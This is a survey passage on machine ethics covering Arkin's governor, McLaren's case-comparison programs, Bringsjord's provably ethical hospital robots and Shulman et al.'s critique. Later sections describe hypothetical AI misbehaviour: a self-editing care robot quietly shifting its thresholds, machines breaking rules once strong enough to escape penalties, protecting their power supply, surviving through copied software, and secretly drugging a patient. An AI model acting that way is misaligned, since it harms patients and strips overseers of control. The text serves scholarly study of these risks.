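*Crimes of Dispassion* challenges the idea that taking emotion out of killing would make war more ethical. It places autonomous weapons in the history of systematic killing, which has degraded both the killers and their victims. On this view, people can commit atrocities calmly as well as in anger, following a procedure once they have reduced their victims to items to be processed.

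Arkin worries about "numbed killing" by drone operators, who kill people from almost halfway around the world and may feel no regret. He concludes that something must restrain the technology. He also argues that a robot that obeys the laws of war shows a kind of compassion, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded.

The laws of war set only a minimum standard. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is asleep or running away, but may also choose not to. Arkin's robot has no such choice and attacks whenever an obligation to attack holds and the other checks succeed. Whether the loss of mercy matters more than the atrocities the robot might prevent depends on how often soldiers show mercy and how often they commit crimes, and Arkin's evidence covers only the crimes.

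### Policy and use

Arkin continued to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. His publication list, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes two 2015 articles on the subject. He argues in the title of one that a ban would be premature because robots could reduce civilian casualties.

US policy has concentrated on human control and official approval. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. It also doesn't require a component like Arkin's governor. A weapon could comply through its design, testing and operating procedures even if its software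 didn't represent any law of war. In Moor's terms, such a weapon would be at most an implicit ethical agent.

Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly called for further consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025 and ended without a treaty.

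Researchers were still debating in 2025 whether engineers can build ethics into weapons. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, published that year, includes chapters by Elke Schwarz on the challenges of "algorithmic ethics" for lethal autonomous weapons and by Jens Hälterlein on ideas of responsible AI in the Future Combat Air System, a European armament project.

Arkin's governor has no documented use in the field. He and his students describe it running only in their simulator, and Communications of the ACM reported that it wasn't clear whether or when the Defense Department intended to use the system.

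## Software that retrieves ethical cases or proves actions permissible

Arkin's governor compares each proposed attack with constraints that people encoded in advance. Two articles in the 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* took opposite views of how much a machine can decide by reasoning from encoded rules. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, thought ethical principles were too abstract for a machine to apply by deduction. His programs find or compare cases and leave the decision to a person. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wanted a robot to act only when it had a proof that the action was permissible.

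### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

McLaren wrote his first program, Truth-Teller, with Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh. It takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and produces a short written comparison. The method comes from casuistry, which tries to resolve a moral problem by comparing it with cases whose answers are clearer. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) cites a five-step version by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner identifies the principles and duties involved, lists the possible actions, and works out how cases of this type can differ in morally relevant ways. She then finds, for each action, a paradigm case in which it would be justified, and checks which paradigm the new case is closest to. Truth-Teller doesn't carry out the whole procedure, but it makes the kind of comparison used in the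 last step.

In the main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

Truth-Teller can't read these stories. It needs each one represented as a network showing the people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action.

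| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Who would hear the truth | The client | The league authority |
| Reasons to tell it | The client's right to know what he is buying; the client's right to know that Victor is inexperienced; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; enforcing the rules of the game |
| Reasons to stay silent | Money; professional status | A competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

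The program also has two hierarchies that let it match items that aren't identical. One contains about 80 relationships, grouped under broader types such as relationships of high trust. The other contains reasons, grouped under four headings that McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

Truth-Teller first aligns the two cases. It pairs the client's rights with the rules of baseball because both come under fairness. Victor has no reason that corresponds to setting children an example, so the program marks that reason as a difference between the cases.

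It then labels each reason by how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. One reason is stronger than another if it is more critical, or if it scores higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. The two fairness reasons are equally critical, altruistic and principled. But a lawyer owes his client more trust and duty than a coach owes the players on other teams, so Victor's reason is stronger.

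In the third phase, the program chooses which similarities and differences to present, and in the fourth it turns them into English. Its text on Victor and Terry gives the client's trust as a reason why telling the truth is better supported in Victor's case. The reasons it gives for Terry's case are that children may learn from him, the team's advantage from silence is probably small, and his reasons for honesty are all principled and unselfish. The text doesn't recommend that either man tell the truth.

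The program handles the comparison differently when Victor's case is paired with a more serious one. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The man asks where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The program begins with the danger to Judy's life and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It doesn't discuss which man has the better case for honesty.

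In the first comparison, the program mixes a judgement about Victor's motives with a judgement about what he should do. Victor hopes that honesty will bring him goodwill, and the program treats this selfish reason as a weakness in his case for telling the truth. The motive may make him less admirable, but the client has the same right to know either way.

### The ethicists' grades

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first set contained 20 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of cases, plus two comparisons written by people. The ethicists knew the set was mixed but not which comparisons came from the program. In a second test, they gave one set of grades to five comparisons as a group, all involving Victor.

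| Comparisons | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor wrote the two human texts. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. This is encouraging, but two texts are too few to show how well people do the task, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. McLaren and Ashley admitted both problems and thought a stricter test would be premature. The acknowledgements list Strong, whose procedure helped inspire the program, among the participants in the evaluation.

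Several of the ethicists who graded the program pointed out that it never tests how a dilemma would change if the facts were different, although people do this all the time when they think about ethics. Some also questioned its more abstract matches. For example, it classes both Victor's money and his professional status as "producing benefit", which is true but not very informative.

### SIROCCO and the engineers' cases

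McLaren's second program, SIROCCO, takes one dilemma and looks for principles and past cases that might help someone analyse it. It covers engineering ethics, where it could draw on a large collection of real decisions by the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body. The board, made up of seven licensed engineers, interprets the society's code of ethics in particular cases. NSPE now counts more than 650 opinions.

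These opinions are useful because the code is so general. Suppose an engineer discovers dangerous wiring in a client's building, and the client, who is about to sell it, tells her to keep quiet. She has a duty to protect the public and to keep her client's information confidential. The two principles don't specify how serious the danger must be before the first outweighs the second, or whether telling the buyer is enough.

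McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define ethical principles by stating conditions that a program could apply deductively. Experts instead explain a decision by linking a principle to the specific facts that made it relevant. Over many cases, these links come to define the principle by its examples, which is what McLaren means by an extensional definition. A safety principle, for example, is defined by the situations in which experts thought it applied.

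SIROCCO represents each case as a chronology of facts in a limited language, and McLaren built a web tool to help people encode cases consistently. A chronology preserves the order of events, which can matter ethically. An engineer who promised confidentiality before she learned the wiring was dangerous is in a different position from one who promised it afterwards.

McLaren tested whether the experts' links helped SIROCCO predict which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new problem. He compared it with a version that lacked the links and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO did better than both.

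Comparing SIROCCO with its own reduced version gives stronger evidence than comparing it with a text-search program. The text-search program works from ordinary prose, while SIROCCO receives facts that a person has already selected and put into its language, so some of its advantage could come from that person's work. Removing only the links avoids this problem. The result supports McLaren's claim that experts' past applications of a principle contain information that its wording lacks. Neither comparison tests whether engineers make better decisions with SIROCCO's help.

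### Why McLaren left the decision to a person

In his chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren gives several reasons why ethics is hard to program. People can't easily apply abstract principles by formal deduction, so he considers the usual tools of logicians "not applicable". Philosophers don't agree on the best ethical theory, and programmers have to simplify and subjectively interpret any theory they implement. People also bring very different beliefs to ethical decisions, often including religious ones, and no one fully understands how they use them.

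If McLaren is right, a program's verdict would hide several disputed choices: which theory it used, how its programmer simplified the theory, and whose beliefs it adopted. A list of relevant cases still influences the engineer, since she may never think of a case the program missed, but it hides less because she can read the cases and reject the comparison.

This division of work also suits the engineers and students for whom McLaren intended SIROCCO. He planned an ethics tutor based on one of his programs, and students learn more from working out why two cases differ than from being given the answer. A robot in a hospital at night can't use such a program in the same way, because somebody would have to read the cases before it could act.

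### Rules that a machine can prove things with

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that people choose an ethical code, translate it into logic, and let the robot perform only actions it can prove permissible under the code. They didn't favour any particular ethical theory, so a hospital could use utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict prohibitions on mercy killing.

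They give three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state their theories as sentences and argue from them, and logic has been very successful in computer science. The most important reason is that a proof can justify trust in a robot. An engineer who tests a robot in a thousand situations still doesn't know what it will do in the next one, but a proof covers every situation that satisfies its premises. In the talk *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) called logic "our only hope". The article more cautiously allows that someone might find another approach.

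In this notation, P → Q means "if P, then Q", ¬P means "not P", and P ∧ Q means "P and Q". The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be proved from those on its left.

Bringsjord and colleagues give a small example of a proof, with two premises: Mary loves Tom, and if one person loves another, the second also loves the first. The proof starts by assuming that Tom doesn't love Mary. But the premises imply that he does, so the assumption is false and Tom loves Mary. They chose this style, called natural deduction, because people can follow it. Many automated provers use resolution, which produces proofs that are almost unreadable to anyone but specialists.

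Deontic logic adds obligation. In its standard version, ○P means that P ought to be the case. An action is forbidden if it ought not to happen (○¬P) and permissible if it isn't forbidden (¬○¬P). One of the axioms rules out opposite obligations:

○P → ¬○¬P

If a patient ought to receive a drug, then it can't also be true that she ought not to receive it.

Standard deontic logic doesn't record who has the obligation, which is a serious gap when two robots share a ward. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic that the philosopher John Horty had developed for agents and their actions. Its two main operators, written here as words, are:

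- ought(R, P): robot R ought to see to it that P
- does(R, P): robot R sees to it that P

Besides the code, the robot must reason from facts about its surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan, and general truths, such as the rule that if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is later than the third. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that all of this would come to at most four million formulas, and thought provers could already handle sets of that size quickly enough.

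### What Athena does

Arkoudas had written Athena, an interactive proof system that works with automatic tools. The user can send a formula to a theorem prover, which searches for a proof that it follows from the premises. She can also send it to a model finder, which tries to show that it doesn't follow by finding a possible situation in which all the premises are true and the formula is false. She can use either result in a longer argument, and she can write programs that run many such searches.

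The method needs a person because the automatic tools sometimes fail to find an answer. The robot must then suspend its action while a team of human overseers works out whether the action is permissible. Bringsjord writes in his slides that people must help "because machines are such dim reasoners".

Waiting for the overseers when the prover can't decide is a safe default for an action such as an amputation, but it is less safe when delay does harm. If a patient stops breathing and the prover can't decide whether the robot may move her, waiting could kill her. The designers would need a different default for emergencies, and they couldn't use the prover to choose it.

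### Two robots in an intensive care unit

The article's main example is set in a hospital in 2020, then 14 years in the future. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover gradually. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug.

R1 could end its patient's life support without authorisation to give her organs to five people on a waiting list, an action Bringsjord and colleagues call *term*. R2 could withhold the pain medicine for a time to save the hospital money, which they call *delay*.

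The robots could operate under any of four codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is a code for R2 that is closer to common sense, and O* extends it to R1.

J → ought(R1, term)

J* → J ∧ ought(R2, delay)

O → ought(R2, ¬delay)

O* → O ∧ ought(R1, ¬term)

The team also ranked the four possible outcomes. In the best, both patients receive proper care. It is bad if R2 withholds the medicine while R1 keeps its patient alive, worse if R1 ends life support while R2 gives the medicine, and worst if both robots do the wrong thing. They then asked, for each code, whether one could prove that the best outcome would occur.

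| Code | What the robots must do | Outcomes the code allows | Can one prove the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | The two worst | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 withholds the medicine | Only the worst | No |
| O | R2 gives the medicine | The best, or R1 ends life support | No |
| O* | R2 gives the medicine and R1 maintains life support | Only the best | Yes |

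The proof for O* is short. If O* is in force, so is O, and R2 ought not to delay the medicine. O* also requires R1 not to end life support. If both robots do what they ought to, both patients receive proper care, which is the best outcome.

The result for O is the example's best argument for the team's method. Nothing in O is cruel, and both patients may do well under it. But O contains no rule for R1, so one can't prove that R1 will leave the life support on. A failed proof reveals this gap before anyone switches the robots on, while testing could easily miss it if R1 happened to behave well in every trial.

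The example is less convincing as a way to choose a code, because people must first decide which outcome they want before the logic can show which code leads to it. Bringsjord and colleagues say the search establishes that O* is the right setting because only O* leads to the best outcome, but they had already decided which outcome was best. If an administrator thought that saving five people and some money mattered most, and so ranked the outcome with both misdeeds first, the same search would select J*.

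The team reported implementing the example and described how readers could check it with any standard theorem prover. The example was still only reasoning about two imaginary robots, with two actions and no sensors.

### When someone has already broken a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues discuss three problems with their method. One is speed, since more expressive logics usually take longer to search. Another is that the method can't help in areas where people can't write down an ethical code. They recommend not using robots for life-or-death work in those areas.

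The remaining problem is the most serious, because it can make the logic contradict itself. The method is designed for robots that always meet their obligations, but those robots will work with people who don't. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the difficulty in 1963, and the team gives a hospital version. Let *s* mean that Jones performs life-saving surgery and *t* mean that he tells the patient he will.

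1. ○s: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t): It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

All four statements can be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient (○t), while the last two imply that he ought not to (○¬t). An axiom rules out opposite obligations, so the four statements produce a contradiction.

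In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a surgeon's failure to operate led to a contradiction, a robot allowed to do whatever it can prove permissible could prove that it may end the life support of a patient in another room. The safeguard would fail completely when a person had behaved badly, even though every step of the proof was valid.

Logicians have developed deontic logics that avoid this result, and Bringsjord and colleagues were working to adapt and automate them. A hospital would still have to make sure that its robots used such a logic and that no other combination of rules and facts produced a contradiction.

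### What the proof takes for granted

A valid proof guarantees that its conclusion is true if its premises are true. In the hospital example, the premises include the ethical code, the facts about the patients, and the assumption that the robots do what they ought to. Any of these could be wrong, and the proof would still be valid.

Errors can enter the code when people translate it from English into logic. In the preprint of the article, the formula for J* requires R2 to delay the medicine, but the English explanation beside it assigns the delay to R1. A careful reader can work out that the explanation is wrong. If the mistake had been in the formula, a theorem prover would have reasoned validly from the wrong rule, because it uses only the formula.

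A faithful translation can also have unwanted consequences. Bringsjord and colleagues give a formula for the first of Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. The formula requires every robot to see to it that no state of affairs that would injure any human occurs. Read literally, this makes every robot responsible for preventing every injury to anyone in the world. A hospital robot that followed it would have a reason to leave its patient and look for accidents.

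McLaren's objection also applies to the Rensselaer team's approach. To avoid relying on vague principles, the team would have ethicists write specific rules that classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. This can work where the procedures are few and familiar. But McLaren studied the engineers' opinions because experts often decide what a principle requires only when they see a particular case. If the same is true in medicine, the rules will never cover every case the robot encounters.

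The assumption that robots meet their obligations is even more important. In the example, the team assumes that a robot fulfils any obligation of an especially strict kind, and leaves the person using the interactive system to establish that the obligations in the code are of this kind. Without this premise, the proof would show only that R1 ought to maintain life support, not that it does. Engineers have to make the premise true by building a robot that cannot act without passing the check.

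### A robot with one rule

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs of Tufts University examines how false or missing inputs can lead even a perfect ethical reasoner to do wrong. Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot is in a room with several towers of different colours. The red one belongs to someone who is absent, and the operator owns the rest. The rule is so simple that if the robot does wrong, the fault must lie in the information it applies the rule to.

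The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower. The operator then has it turn to face the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the cans because it has no information connecting moving forward with knocking something over.

Its programmer can add that connection, but others are missing. The red tower might stand out of sight behind a green one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers or repaint them, the programmer has to foresee many more ways to cause the same result. This is a form of the frame problem, an old problem in AI of how a machine can work out which consequences of an action matter without checking them all. A robot that considers too few consequences will break its rule by accident, but one that tries to consider them all may never finish, which would be dangerous for a military robot under attack.

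The hospital robots could fail in the same way. R1's code forbids *term*, but R1 might still kill its patient by moving a bed that pulls a plug out of the wall. The proof covers this only if somebody has included the facts about beds, cables and plugs.

Briggs then has the operator lie to three versions of the robot. The first accepts everything it is told, so the operator says that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. The second gives its own working sensors priority over what people say, so he claims that the owner has just given him the red tower, which no sensor can check. The third rejects an operator's claims once he has given an unethical order. He can no longer fool it, but it is also useless to honest people, because a user who forgets which tower is which can't explain the mistake.

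The robot therefore needs to know whether the operator meant to do wrong. Briggs breaks this into three facts: whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that the order would break it, and whether he still wants the robot to obey. The robot could ask him, pointing out that going straight will knock down the red tower. An honest operator will probably apologise and change the order. But a dishonest one can lie here too, so the robot would have to judge whether to trust his answers partly from the answers themselves.

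Briggs suggests that a robot could keep a measure of trust for each operator, lower it when that operator is to blame for a violation, and use it to decide how hard to look for deception. He admits that this measure would be difficult to calculate. He thinks the problems of machine ethics are largely the general, long-standing problems of AI, which researchers might solve, but perhaps only in the distant future.

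### The logicists' reply

Bringsjord's group has developed its logic in a way that partly answers Briggs. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) uses a logic with modal operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. A robot with this logic could represent Briggs's three facts about the operator as formulas and reason from them.

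They applied it to an AI that controls a gun. In their first simulation, the AI locks the weapon of a man who is about to attack people in a car park. It reasons that killing someone prevents that person from reaching any future goal, and that this is forbidden unless an exception applies. In the second, the AI lets someone shoot the attacker to save four police officers.

The exception comes from the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In the team's version, an action passes if it meets all of these conditions:

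- It isn't forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and doesn't intend the bad ones.
- The bad effects aren't the means of achieving the good ones.
- The agent would prefer a situation in which the action wasn't necessary.

The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, took less than a second on an ordinary laptop to prove that the gun must lock in the first simulation, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock in the second. These times help answer the worry about speed, at least for small problems. But three seconds is a long time for a police officer whose gun won't fire, and a real street would involve far more facts than either simulation.

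The new operators help less with finding out what is true. Some of the conditions depend on the intentions of the person holding the gun, which no camera can observe directly. Bringsjord and colleagues say that a guarding AI should be able to learn a human's intentions, but they don't explain how. An attacker who convinced the AI that he was defending himself would be using the same trick as the operator who claimed to own the red tower.

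The team has a more practical answer to the problem of a machine that escapes its own check. A critic might object that hackers could simply remove the AI from a weapon. The team would put the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, as it had already proposed for robots, though it concedes that the challenge is real and needs a longer discussion. Such hardware would make the rules harder for a hacker, or the robot's other software, to bypass, but it would also make mistakes in the rules harder to correct. It wouldn't have protected the red tower from the order to go straight, because the robot checked that order and found nothing wrong with it.

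## Four assumptions the systems shared

MedEthEx, EthEl, the ethical governor, McLaren's case programs and the Rensselaer hospital robots do different jobs and reason in different ways, but their designers took many of the same things for granted. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, listed four assumptions that they found in machine ethics:

- People design the machines, and the machines can't alter their own architectures.
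- People will stay more powerful than the machines, so they can give the machines reasons to cooperate.
- Engineers can test the machines in surroundings much like those where they will work.
- Designers will proceed in small steps, with plenty of opportunity for people to supervise.

The paper is three pages long. Its authors were visiting fellows at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from very capable AI. They accepted that the assumptions fit the near future well and make the designer's job much easier, but they objected that none of the four has to hold for a machine at least as capable as a person.

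A designer who can count on these conditions can leave a lot out of the program. EthEl, for example, has no rule against stopping a patient from telephoning his family, because it has no way to stop him. Shulman and colleagues say that such fixed features of a machine's situation implicitly supply some of its goals. If the features change, those goals disappear, and nothing in the program replaces them.

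### Where the assumptions came from

For the assumption about architecture, Shulman and colleagues cite Veruggio's 2006 paper *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, which summarises a project by more than 50 scientists and technologists. The choice is surprising because Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, wrote about the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and deliberately left the robots' own ethics for later. He also limited his scope to about a decade.

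Veruggio never writes that robots can't alter their architecture. One of the four views of robots he lists comes close, holding that robots are only machines and will never have more autonomy than their designers gave them. But another holds that robots will surpass people morally and intellectually. Veruggio himself expects robots to learn about their surroundings and their own behaviour, and sometimes to act in ways their designers couldn't predict.

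His safeguards are better evidence for the assumption. He wanted operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy, and he wanted robots to have a recorder like an aircraft's black box and hardware and software keys to prevent improper use. When he considered who might change a robot's behaviour for the worse, he mentioned ill-intentioned people but not the robot itself.

Shulman and colleagues cite an article by Wallach, Allen and Smit for the assumptions about testing and small steps. Wallach (2007) wrote about the same subjects in the same journal issue, in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. There he stated the assumption about small steps openly and gave a reason for it. He thought engineers faced countless challenges before they could even approach human-level machines, and would therefore have "many opportunities to fine tune or relinquish further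 research".

But Wallach allowed that machines might change themselves. He wanted advanced systems to have values and controls that they could hardly override, and something like a virtuous character that they neither could nor would dismantle. He also wanted to limit their capacity to reproduce or to create new machines without moral constraints. These precautions would be pointless for a machine that can't alter itself or build another. Wallach saw the problem but offered no design that would solve it.

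Shulman and colleagues cite nobody for the assumption that people will stay more powerful, so their evidence about what the field assumed is uneven. The systems themselves are better evidence.

### The systems compared

| System | Can't alter its own architecture | People stay more powerful | Tests resemble use | Small, supervised steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Yes. The team trains it and corrects its rule | Yes. It only gives advice | For its 18 cases, but no trial with doctors | Yes. The team built an adviser before a robot |
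| EthEl | Yes. The designers fixed its principle in the code | Yes. It can only remind or notify | Partly. A robot ran the program, but not in a trial with patients | Yes. It uses the adviser's principle |
| Ethical governor | Yes, with limited adaptation. It can disable weapons during a mission | Yes, but the robot is armed | No. The simulator supplied the facts | Planned. People would review new rules between missions |
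| Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | Yes. People encode the cases | Yes. A person makes the decision | Partly. The tests didn't cover users' decisions | Yes. People can add and correct cases |
| Rensselaer hospital robots | Yes. The proof depends on it | Yes. Overseers decide when the prover can't | A proof replaces the test, but its premises may not match the ward | Partly. People check the code before switching the robots on |

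The columns on architecture and power have almost no exceptions, so Shulman and colleagues were right about these systems even where their citations were weak. The column on tests differs in that most designers needed their tests to resemble real use, but few had shown that the tests did.

MedEthEx depends on the assumptions least because it only advises doctors, who can ignore it and may notice a mistake in its principle before anyone acts on it. EthEl issues reminders without this check, so its designers had to predict what it would encounter. Yale Scientific uses almost the same robot as an example of a machine with so little autonomy that its designers can foresee every ethically difficult situation, including a patient's refusal of medicine.

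Wallach, however, expected people to end up treating some advisory programs as decision makers. He warned that doctors might come to rely on a program's advice, and might feel uneasy about ignoring it if lawyers could later read a computerised record of it. If that happened with MedEthEx, it could have as much influence as a machine that acts, without any change to its code.

The governor's entry on architecture needs qualifying because its adaptor can switch off weapons during a mission. The adaptor can only restrict the robot, so a faulty one may leave it without weapons it needs or fail to switch one off in time, but can't add a weapon or target that people have ruled out.

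The Rensselaer team relied more than the others on the architecture staying fixed, because its proofs protect patients only if a robot can't bypass the check. The team later proposed unalterable hardware, which made this assumption an engineering requirement, and it came closest of all these designers to stating the assumption openly.

### A thought experiment about a robot that edits itself

Shulman and colleagues argue that if a machine can alter its own architecture, its goals must be reflectively consistent, meaning that they would not lead it to replace them with different ones. Otherwise, the goals its designers gave it are a poor guide to its later behavior. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) set a stricter standard in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, challenging researchers to build systems that provably keep human-friendly values even if they improve themselves repeatedly.

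The following thought experiment adds two abilities to the Andersons' EthEl to show how a machine could fail this standard without any hostile aim.

In the earlier example, a medicine is due at 10:00, with a maximum harm of 1 that takes four hours to occur. The ordinary robot notifies the doctor of a refusal just after noon, when the difference in harm between notifying and not notifying exceeds 1.

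Suppose the robot can edit the doctor's entry for maximum harm. Its designers reasonably allow this because the entry is only an estimate and experience might improve it. They have the robot lower the figure a little each time the doctor marks a call as unnecessary. She does this often, because patients usually still look well at noon. After a few weeks, the entry has fallen from 1 to 0.4.

The difference in harm can now never exceed 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The harm clause requires at least 1, so it never applies. The robot waits until 16:00, when the lost benefit clause applies, although the real harm was complete at 14:00. The robot still applies the ethicist's unchanged principle, but to a false number.

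Once the early calls stop, the doctor's feedback won't correct the mistake either, because she can mark only the calls she receives.

The designers could copy Arkin's adaptor and let the robot raise the entry but never lower it. This would protect the patient from late calls but lead to more unnecessary ones.

Suppose instead that the robot can't edit the entry but can retrain its principle on its own experience. One day its email fails, and at 13:00 the robot still hasn't reached the doctor. The patient takes the medicine a few minutes later and is fine, so the robot stores this as a case in which not notifying the doctor was right.

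The difference between notifying and not notifying at 13:00 was (1.5, 1.5, −2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, respectively. Notifying would be preferable under the old harm clause, so the learning program has to tighten that clause to fit the new case. It also has to loosen the low-stakes clause so that not notifying is preferable.

| Condition | Old principle | Retrained principle |
|---|---|---|
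| Harm clause | Δharm prevention ≥ 1 | Δharm prevention ≥ 2 |
| Harm condition in the low stakes clause | Δharm prevention ≥ −1 | Δharm prevention ≥ −1.5 |
| When the robot notifies the doctor | Just after 12:00 | 14:00 |

The retrained robot calls the doctor at the moment when none of the harm can be avoided any longer.

An ethicist who checked the new thresholds against MedEthEx's 18 cases would find nothing wrong. Those cases use whole levels of harm, so the difference between the two actions is always 0, 2 or 4 in either direction, and thresholds of 1 and 2 separate the cases in the same way. The change matters only for a robot that tracks harm continuously over time, as EthEl does.

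In both versions, the robot works as designed, but it applies its duties only to reminders and calls. It doesn't score editing an estimate or storing a case, so its principle doesn't determine whether it should do either. To be reflectively consistent, the robot would have to evaluate changes to itself by their effects on the patient.

### When a machine could resist

Shulman and colleagues thought the field relied on people's greater power to make cooperation worthwhile for a machine. Suppose a machine would gain 10 points by breaking a rule, but people have a 30% chance of catching it and imposing a penalty of 50. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it does better by keeping the rule. If it becomes strong enough to prevent the penalty, its expected loss is zero and it does better by breaking the rule. Shulman and colleagues conclude that such a machine must want the same outcomes as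 people, and want them for their own sake.

None of the systems in the table has the bargaining relationship this describes. EthEl notifies the doctor because it has no way to resist her, not because it would lose something by failing to. The assumption that people stay more powerful still holds for EthEl, but it matters for a simpler reason than the one Shulman and colleagues give.

Wallach suggested that designers might make a machine respond to punishment by having it count a loss of power, slower access to information or being turned off as a failure to achieve its goals. This could discourage bad behaviour in a machine that cannot avoid the punishment. But it would also give a more capable machine a reason to protect its power supply, so the method is safe only as long as people are more powerful than the machine.

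Wallach also reported the roboticist Jordan Pollack's argument that people could stop a threat from computers by interfering with the supply of parts, since computers take considerable resources and infrastructure to produce. Shulman and colleagues point out, however, that anyone can copy software onto existing hardware. Cutting off new chips would slow the spread of a dangerous program but wouldn't remove the copies already running.

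A stronger machine might cooperate anyway. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the AI researcher Gary Drescher (2009) argued that people can sometimes have a reason to cooperate even when they can't influence each other. In his example, two players each choose in secret whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing.

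Whatever the other player does, defecting pays a dollar more. But if both players reason perfectly and know this about each other, they will reach the same answer. Each can therefore expect $99 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, and Drescher concludes that each should cooperate.

He hoped that arguments of this kind might help people decide what values an AI should have, but they offer little protection against a much more capable machine. Drescher admitted that such close symmetry may be rare in real life, and that he knew of no fully satisfactory treatment of less rational players. A superintelligence would have no obvious reason to expect its decisions to match those of the people it was dealing with.

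### When the machine's abilities outgrow its tests

Engineers can learn a lot from a test if the machine later faces similar situations with similar abilities. Shulman and colleagues argue that a machine's knowledge, surroundings, abilities and incentives will all change as it becomes more sophisticated. A motivational system that produced good behaviour early on could then produce catastrophic behaviour.

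EthEl shows how this could happen on a small scale. Its principle works partly because the robot has so few options. Suppose an engineer gives it a better arm and lets it make tea, and the robot can now hide the medicine in the patient's cup. Hiding the medicine prevents the harm and secures the benefit, but it violates the patient's autonomy. On EthEl's scale, the lowest score for autonomy is −1, which is also the score for notifying the doctor. If both actions would prevent the harm and preserve the benefit, their scores are identical:

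Notify the doctor = (*h*, *b*, −1)

Hide the medicine = (*h*, *b*, −1)

The principle therefore can't distinguish notifying a doctor from secretly drugging a patient. It ranks both above doing nothing once enough harm is at stake. Tests of the original robot couldn't have revealed this, because that robot couldn't make tea and so had no way to put a drug in a patient's drink.

An ethicist using GenEth could fix this fault with a finer scale for autonomy, but only after someone has thought of the case. Expecting someone to do so is reasonable for one new arm, but much less so for a machine that keeps acquiring abilities its designers didn't plan.

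Allen and colleagues knew that testing had limits. They wrote that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, with different teams building its components, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Wallach wanted people to restrict machines to contexts where they could be relied on to act safely. These authors thought people would partly have to enforce the similarity between tests and use. This position is stronger than assuming the similarity, but it works only if people can recognise when a machine has left its tested context and can bring it back.

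### When progress stops being gradual

Shulman and colleagues' final challenge comes from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. They add that once engineers build one superintelligent machine, people could soon run billions of copies, far more than there are human researchers, so capabilities might jump suddenly. A superintelligent machine would be free to pursue whatever goals it had at that point, even if its designers had planned to improve them in the next version.

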